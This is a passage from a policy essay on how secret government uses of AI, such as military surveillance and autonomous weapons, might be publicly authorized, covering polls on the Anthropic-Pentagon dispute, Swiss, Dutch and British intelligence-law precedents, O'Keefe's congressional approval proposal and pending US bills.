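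In practice, the uniform rule has come from the government as buyer, through Hegseth's memo and the draft procurement rules that *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes. A company that objects can still refuse to sell to the government, but it can no longer negotiate.

### A supplier can't see which secrets are authorized

Some secret operations have good authorization. Congress publicly approved the surveillance of foreigners under Section 702, for example, even though the list of targets was classified. A supplier usually can't see the court orders, legal opinions or congressional briefings that would distinguish such an operation from one that nobody outside the executive knows about. It will often be wrong if it guesses which operations are authorized, and refusing to help with anything secret would withhold its product from many legitimate ones.

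A company that sets a fixed limit on a type of use doesn't have to guess whether each use is authorized. A locksmith who gets a stranger's request to open a house at midnight can ask for proof of ownership, or she can refuse all midnight jobs without knowing who owns the house. Neither amounts to a claim that the house is hers. The government knows what authority it has, so it is reasonable to expect it to cite the public law it relies on. But a fixed rule will sometimes exclude the real owner, or a program that Congress has approved.

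If a company wrongly refuses a government request, the government may lose only time and money, but in a war the delay could lead to deaths. A company that wrongly helps may contribute to surveillance of people who never find out and so can't sue. Astral Codex Ten adds that the company itself might be unable to challenge an illegal request in court, or even mention it, because the details would be classified.

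The objection does show that a company can't credibly refuse a particular operation on the grounds that it lacks authorization, since the company rarely has the evidence. To get that evidence, it would need classified briefings, and it would end up approving operations one by one, which is close to the veto that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking. A company does better to give reasons it knows firsthand, such as that its model makes too many mistakes or that it is unwilling to help with a certain kind of surveillance.

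### What the polls found

Wiblin also argues that Americans want these restrictions, and he asks whether it is democratic to deny people what they want. He cites a poll by The Economist/YouGov (2026), which asked people whether AI companies should be able to restrict the military's use of their tools or the military "should be able to use AI tools any way it wants." The Pentagon had asked for any *lawful* use, so the wording of the second option probably reduced support for the Pentagon's position.

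Some of the other polls came from groups with a stake in the subject. *National Tracking Poll* (2026) comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Demand Progress, which sponsored *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), campaigns against government surveillance. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) is a memo for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) list no outside sponsor.

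| Poll | Date and sample (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult, for the foundation | February 25; 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must they give the military full access? | May restrict 53%; full access 29% |
| The Economist/YouGov | March 6–9; 1,563 adult citizens | Should companies be able to restrict military use, or should the military use AI "any way it wants"? | Companies 44%; military 25%; not sure 32% |
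| Americans for Responsible Innovation | March 6–8; 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses to allow "domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons"? | Negotiate limits or safeguards 41%; require the company to allow them 12%; ban it from US business 16%; not sure 31% |
| Demand Progress | March 6–8; 1,251 likely voters | Should the government be able to compel unrestricted access to AI? | No for military operations 53%; no for analyzing Americans' personal data 66% |
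| Change Research | March 8–12; 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company doesn't want the military to use its AI for certain purposes? | Company decides 42%; compromise 23%; military may use it anyway 17% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23; 1,397 adults | Do you support the military using AI in surveillance "for security purposes"? | Support 45%; oppose 44% |

In every poll that asked about the choice directly, more people supported company limits than opposed them, though supporters were not always a majority. The parties disagreed sharply. YouGov reported that Democrats favored the companies by 64% to 10%, while Republicans favored the military by 47% to 24%.

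The wording affected the answers. Respondents split evenly when Quinnipiac University used the phrase "for security purposes," but 62% said no when Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether the government should be allowed to "continuously track and analyze" Americans' communications and movements. The group's question about a company that refuses also left out the most obvious answer, buying from a different company.

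Some people then exaggerated the results. Rocco (2026) announced the advocacy group's findings under the headline *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, which is roughly right about weapons but not about surveillance. While 76% were concerned about AI surveillance, only 57% supported limits on the government's use of it. An opinion piece in Common Dreams went further and reported that 76% opposed forcing companies to hand over their technology for surveillance, a question the group hadn't asked. Demand Progress got 76% on a similar question in a separate poll, but only among independents, so the writer may have confused the two.

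Even a large majority in a carefully worded poll wouldn't authorize Anthropic to set limits for the government. Survey answers don't bind anyone, and respondents may never have thought about the question before. On February 25, 56% of Morning Consult's respondents had heard little or nothing about the dispute. If a poll could give authority, a president could authorize a secret program by commissioning a survey about "security purposes."

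The respondents did not choose AI companies to represent them either. When Morning Consult asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% named AI companies, 14% the military and 22% an independent scientific or ethics board. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, voters split over who should oversee AI in general, with 28% choosing the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

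The polls weaken Hegseth's claim to speak for the American people, since there is little sign that most Americans wanted what he demanded. But they don't entitle Anthropic's chief executive to speak for the public instead.

### A defense of refusal

A company can defend refusing to supply a model for some purpose, provided it tells the customer in advance and obeys any valid law that requires it to supply the model. It can also publish its reasons and try to persuade voters, but it can't claim to be acting for them or treat its terms of service as the nation's policy on surveillance or weapons.

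Anthropic seems to accept this principle when the government restricts it. According to Gantt, when the government forced Anthropic to disable its newest models in June 2026, the company said such limits belonged in "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." The same standard should apply to permanent limits on what the government may do with AI.

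## Can secret powers be approved in public?

Switzerland, the Netherlands and Britain have each decided publicly what their intelligence services may do in secret. Swiss and Dutch citizens voted on the powers directly. In Britain, Parliament decided after the government admitted that its agencies had been using some of the powers for years.

### Two referendums

Swiss voters approved a new intelligence law on September 25, 2016, by 65.5% to 34.5%. Parliament had passed it a year earlier, but opponents collected the 50,000 signatures needed to force a national vote on a new law. The law lets the Federal Intelligence Service tap phones, bug private rooms, break into computers and search the traffic on internet cables that cross the border. A federal court and the defense minister must approve these measures in advance.

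The government sent every voter a booklet with arguments on both sides. The government expected the service to use the most intrusive targeted measures in about ten cases a year. Voters could find out what the powers were and who would approve their use, but not whom the service would watch or which cables it would search. Turnout was about 43%, and roughly 28% of eligible voters voted yes.

The Dutch vote was much closer. Five students in Amsterdam started a petition against a 2017 law that let the country's two intelligence services intercept internet cable traffic in bulk. They needed 300,000 signatures and got more than 380,000. On March 21, 2018, 49.4% of voters opposed the law, 46.5% supported it and 4% cast blank ballots. Turnout was 51.5%, helped by local elections on the same day.

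The referendum was only advisory, and the government put the law into effect on May 1 anyway. But it promised changes, which parliament later wrote into the law. These required the services to make their interception as targeted as possible, ask permission every year to keep data collected in bulk, and assess a foreign partner before sharing data with it. Voters had therefore changed the rules for a secret power without learning about any of its operations.

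Parliament abolished advisory referendums in July 2018, so opponents could not demand another vote when it loosened some of the rules on cable interception in 2024.

### Britain's admission

British ministers had used an old law much as American officials used Section 215. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give phone companies directions in the interests of national security. GCHQ, the signals intelligence service, relied on such directions to collect communications records in bulk for well over a decade, and MI5, the domestic service, did the same from 2005. The section's wording did not reveal this use. The agencies also held *bulk personal datasets*, large collections of records, such as passport files, that mostly concern people of no interest to them.

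Parliament's intelligence committee revealed the datasets on March 12, 2015. Theresa May, then the home secretary, admitted to the bulk collection of communications records on November 4, when she presented a draft law to replace the old powers. Snowden's leak and several lawsuits had already made it difficult for the government to stay silent.

The opposition Labour Party asked for an independent review of the bulk powers in the Investigatory Powers Bill. David Anderson, the lawyer who reviewed Britain's terrorism laws, carried it out with a security-cleared team that examined about 60 secret case studies. In August 2016 he reported that the agencies had proved their need for bulk interception, bulk communications records and bulk personal datasets. For bulk hacking, he found a distinct but not yet proven case. The House of Commons had already passed the bill in June by 444 votes to 69,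 but the House of Lords could use his findings in its debates. The bill became law that November. Under the act, a minister and a current or former senior judge must both approve each bulk warrant.

In October 2016, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled that both kinds of bulk collection had violated the right to private life until the government disclosed them. The government disclosed the datasets on March 12, 2015, and the communications records on November 4 of that year. The tribunal found the collection lawful after those dates. The agencies were still collecting the same sort of data, but the government had admitted it and published rules for it.

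Openness did not resolve every legal objection. In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Britain's older system for intercepting messages in bulk, which the 2016 act had replaced. The judges accepted that a democracy may intercept messages in bulk, but they found a violation because no independent body had approved the warrants, warrant applications had not described the categories of search terms, and analysts could use search terms linked to a particular person without prior internal approval.

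| | Switzerland, 2016 | Netherlands, 2018 | Britain, 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Voters, in a binding referendum | Voters, in an advisory referendum | Parliament |
| Result | 65.5% for | 49.4% against, 46.5% for | Commons, 444 to 69 for |
| Turnout | About 43% | 51.5% | No public vote |
| When the public learned of the main powers | Before the service received them | Before the law took effect | After years of use |
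| What stayed secret | Targets, cables and search terms | Targets, cables and search terms | Targets, search terms and most datasets |

### What the voters could judge

These cases weaken the claim that secret powers can't survive public debate. People in all three countries argued about types of power while the targets and methods stayed secret, much as Thompson proposed. If admitting to bulk collection had made it useless, the British agencies would have had little reason to ask Parliament to keep it.

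It is much harder to tell whether voters understood the powers. Swiss voters had a single yes-or-no vote on phone taps, hacking and cable searches, and those who voted yes may simply have trusted the government or worried about terrorism. Cable searches were probably the hardest part to judge. The law forbade the intelligence service to use messages whose sender and recipient were both in Switzerland. But a message between two Swiss towns can travel through another country, and Swiss journalists reported in 2024 that the system was capturing domestic traffic. In late 2025 the Federal Administrative Court held that the cable searches did not adequately protect basic rights and gave lawmakers five years to fix the law. Many voters who approved the cable searches probably misunderstood what the searches involved.

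The British vote has a different weakness, which is that legislators were deciding about programs that already existed and that the agencies called vital, so a member who voted no could be blamed for the next attack. The Swiss and Dutch votes came before the services could use their new powers on cables, when refusing was easier. Britain's example also doesn't suggest that governments disclose such programs willingly, since it took a leak and litigation to get Britain's disclosed.

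A public debate about a type of power can also become outdated when the technology changes. Britain dealt with one such change publicly in 2024, when Parliament amended the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to relax the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, partly because the intelligence agencies wanted to train AI models on them. Critics thought the new category was too loose, but they could read the proposal and object before Parliament voted.

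### O'Keefe's plan for Congress

The United States has no national referendums, so an American version of this would depend on Congress. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, Cullen O'Keefe (2026) proposes that Congress approve the riskiest government AI systems one at a time, somewhat as the Senate confirms senior officials.

O'Keefe argues that AI removes a check that nobody had to write into law. A president who wants to abuse his power needs thousands of soldiers and civil servants to help, and some of them will refuse, leak or worry about going to prison. An AI system could do the work of a whole department without refusing, leaking or fearing prison. O'Keefe argues that the design of such a system would matter at least as much as who heads the department. He doubts that Congress can write rules in advance for every design decision, but thinks it can judge a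 specific system presented to it.

The scheme has five parts:

1. Congress names the high-risk uses, which O'Keefe calls "Protected Use Cases." His candidates are criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence work and domestic military deployments.
2. Congress bans AI from those uses by default. It approves some things in advance, such as testing and perhaps narrow AI systems that are unlikely to replace many officials.
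3. The president sends Congress a detailed proposal for a particular system. It describes the technology, the test results, the safeguards, who may use the system and for what, and which later modifications are allowed.
4. The two branches negotiate, and Congress votes on an ordinary bill that makes an exception for that system. The ban stays in place for everything else.
5. A new office, the Congressional AI Research Office, supplies experts who work only for Congress.

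Officials who willfully broke the ban, and companies that willfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. A supplier usually can't tell which secret operations have been authorized, but under this scheme it could ask which act of Congress had approved the system and then read the act.

### A classified system, step by step

O'Keefe mentions classified systems only briefly, saying that the new office would have cleared staff and secure computers to assess them. Readers have to infer how the rest would work. For example, the imaginary Defense Department agency wanted a language model to profile a million American phone owners in search of a terrorist group's contacts. Domestic intelligence analysis is on O'Keefe's list, so the agency could build and test a prototype but not use it in operations.

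The agency would then divide its proposal in two. In the public part, it could disclose its plan to combine purchased location records with its own files to find contacts of foreign terrorists, as well as how many Americans this would affect, how long it would keep the profiles and what reports it would make. In the classified part, it could name the terrorist group, the data brokers and the intelligence sources. Cleared staff would test the prototype and might discover that most of the people it flagged were innocent. Members could read the staff's assessment in a secure room and then vote on the public text.

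If Congress approved the program, it would be at step 1 on the four-step scale of authorization, because a public law would name the activity. Voters would know which members had supported profiling Americans, without the terrorist group learning that the agency was looking for it. If Congress said no, the agency could not rely on Executive Order 12333 instead, since a statute would forbid the project.

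Whether secret powers can be approved in public depends on how much the public text reveals. A pending U.S. Senate bill shows how easily the wording can go wrong. The *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on June 2, 2026, would ban most fully autonomous weapons. The secretary of defense could request an exception, with a classified annex on matters such as military necessity and legal compliance. Congress would have to approve the exception in a joint resolution "specifically naming the system and the authorized mission set."

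But the bill also prescribes the wording of the resolution and leaves only the date blank. The resolution approves "the autonomous weapon system described in the request" that the secretary submitted on that date. A voter who read it would learn only that Congress had approved some autonomous weapon. The drafters would have to fix this contradiction for the vote to authorize anything the public could recognize.

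Some projects could not be described even in general terms without giving them away. For these, O'Keefe's scheme would require either telling the public more than the agencies would accept or holding a vote on a vague text. The problem is smaller because his list of uses that need approval is mostly domestic. The use of AI in the strikes on Iran and the capture of Maduro would not have needed approval, so the scheme would not cover most of the classified uses of AI that the public knows about.

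### Could Congress do the job?

O'Keefe concedes that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that giving it more to decide could cripple the government. Members who dislike a program under Executive Order 12333 currently need a majority to stop it. Under O'Keefe's default ban, gridlock would instead keep programs from starting, because the president would need a majority to approve them and, in the Senate, would normally need 60 votes to end debate.

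Requiring congressional approval has a serious drawback: senators might block a good system because of an unrelated quarrel, as happened to the renewal of Section 702 when the House attached a ban on digital currency. O'Keefe answers that an automated executive without stronger oversight would be worse, and that early Congresses decided even the number of troops and their daily rations. The historical example is of limited use because soldiers' rations, unlike AI systems, did not need updating every few months. He answers the objection better by proposing advance approvals and a list of permitted modifications, which would let an agency fix a security flaw without returning to Congress.

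Gillibrand's bill deals with delay more directly. A member would have to introduce the resolution within 30 days of the secretary's request, and the committee could hold it for only 20 days. Senators could not filibuster or amend it, and could debate it for at most ten hours. A president could plausibly get an answer within two or three months. But Congress could only accept or reject the request, whereas O'Keefe wants Congress to negotiate over the safeguards. Approval would expire after three years, so the government would have to come back and certify that the system had stayed within its limits.

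Neither procedure would suit an emergency that lasts a weekend. Congress could add a short-term exception, but Bush's repeated findings after September 11 are a reason to let it expire unless Congress votes to extend it.

The objection about expertise is easier to answer. Rockefeller could not evaluate warrantless surveillance in 2003 because he had to meet the briefers without staff. O'Keefe's proposed office would give each party its own experts, with a shared nonpartisan group for less political work. These experts could examine the agencies' tests and run some of their own, and members could try a prototype in a secure room. The executive would still control much of the information and could refuse clearances. But under a default ban it would have a reason to cooperate, because an agency that hid its test results could lose the vote. O'Keefe doubts that expert staff alone would wake Congress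 from its "current slumber."

### The defense bill

Congress has already passed some rules that apply to secret military AI. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes those in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defense policy law. If the Pentagon waives its own review of an autonomous weapon, it must tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon and give the reasons for the waiver. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. An earlier law requires yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

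The 2026 law also orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the Department use it each year. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users, and that seems especially likely for secret systems.

The bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version would require human operators to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the military to keep records of how the weapons select targets. It would also bar AI from making any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Republican majority accepted this text, which closely follows a bill by two senior Democrats. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who had proposed limits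 of her own, took that as a sign of support for "reasonable and not overly dictatorial limits," according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*.

The same committee text largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. If it became law, Congress would have publicly accepted such weapons under certain conditions. A company that refused to support them would then disagree with Congress as well as Hegseth, though the reported provisions do not require anyone to sell. The text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the rival Democratic bills, so it would do less to settle Anthropic's other exception.

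The House version would leave more to the Pentagon, giving it a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its bill 219 to 206 on July 22, a week after Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's bill, partly over the war in Iran.

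By early December, Congress had still not passed a defense bill, and some lawmakers feared that it would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first step toward a combined bill that would fund the government beyond December 11 and might include the defense provisions. He said the text would have to appear that weekend, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that leaders had agreed to add limits on selling AI chips to China. It was not yet public whether the rules on military AI had survived the negotiations.

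This process also falls short of open approval. The Senate committee wrote its version in closed sessions, the full Senate never debated it, and members may get only days to read a bill that authorizes more than $1.1 trillion. The law's text will at least be public, so anyone can object to it afterward.

### The bills on Americans' data

Gillibrand's bill would have the clearest effect on secret surveillance. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI on information about Americans in the United States to track them, map their contacts, give them risk scores or compile dossiers on them. The bill makes exceptions for cyber defense, specific and credible threats to the Department, and people who consent. Another exception covers activity that federal law "expressly" authorizes, but it appears at the end of the last item on the list, so it is unclear whether it applies to the other items.

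The bill has no exemption for classified systems, and it covers the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The imaginary agency could hardly profile a million phone owners under it without a new law. But the CIA, the FBI and ICE could, because the bill covers only the Defense Department. The bill also sets no penalties and creates no right to sue, so enforcement would depend mostly on Congress. The Department would have to notify Congress 15 days before it first used a high-risk category of AI, or within 48 hours afterward in extraordinary circumstances. One notice would cover a whole category, so the armed services committees might not learn about systems added to that category later.

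Senator Adam Schiff's bill would close one possible gap by applying its limits to intelligence support that the Pentagon gives other agencies, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. It would also let employees report misuse of AI confidentially, which matters because outsiders can't see inside secret programs. Neither bill seems to have left committee. In September, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower bill based on her proposal for reporting security incidents. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), that bill addresses model theft and sabotage and would not limit how the Pentagon uses AI.

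The bill to renew Section 702 would by definition apply to classified work. According to Banner and Backbone, the version the House passed in April would add criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules and a monthly review of every FBI search for an American's information. But it has no general warrant requirement and no rule on AI. On November 12, more than two dozen groups asked congressional leaders to keep any renewal out of must-pass bills. They want a warrant requirement and a ban on buying data to avoid it, and they argue that AI makes both more urgent, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*.

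A renewal inside the defense bill would be a public vote only in a weak sense. Members who wanted a warrant requirement would have to vote against the whole defense budget to show it. They would also be voting while the FISA Court's ruling on search filters was still secret. Laperruque reports that FBI Director Kash Patel recently told Congress the court had found over 99% of the bureau's searches compliant, but objects that this figure would not include unlogged searches.

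| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Would it bind classified uses? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of waivers for autonomous weapons | Law | Yes, in the Defense Department |
| Senate committee's AI rules for fiscal 2027 | Under negotiation | Apparently, for military systems; less specific on domestic surveillance |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | In committee | Yes, including at the NSA, but not at the CIA, FBI or ICE |
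| House bill to renew Section 702 | Blocked in the Senate since June | Yes, for searches of those messages, with no rule on AI |
| O'Keefe's approval scheme | A proposal | Yes, for the uses Congress names |

### The next Congress

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They have said they will investigate many things, including federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Such investigations could reveal more than the Pentagon has volunteered, because a committee with majority support can issue subpoenas.

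Passing a law will be harder. Even if every Democrat agreed, a bill would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for bills on AI and national security but considers the scope and timing of any laws uncertain.

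Democrats also haven't decided who should do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their authority. The panel would help little with secret uses unless it had access to classified programs. Members from both parties have formed an AI caucus to help write bills, but it has no power to demand documents.

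The intelligence committees have access, but the Democrats in line to lead them still hope to renew Section 702 before January. If they fail, opponents of warrantless searches will have real leverage in the new Congress, and they could ask for a rule on AI as well as a warrant requirement.
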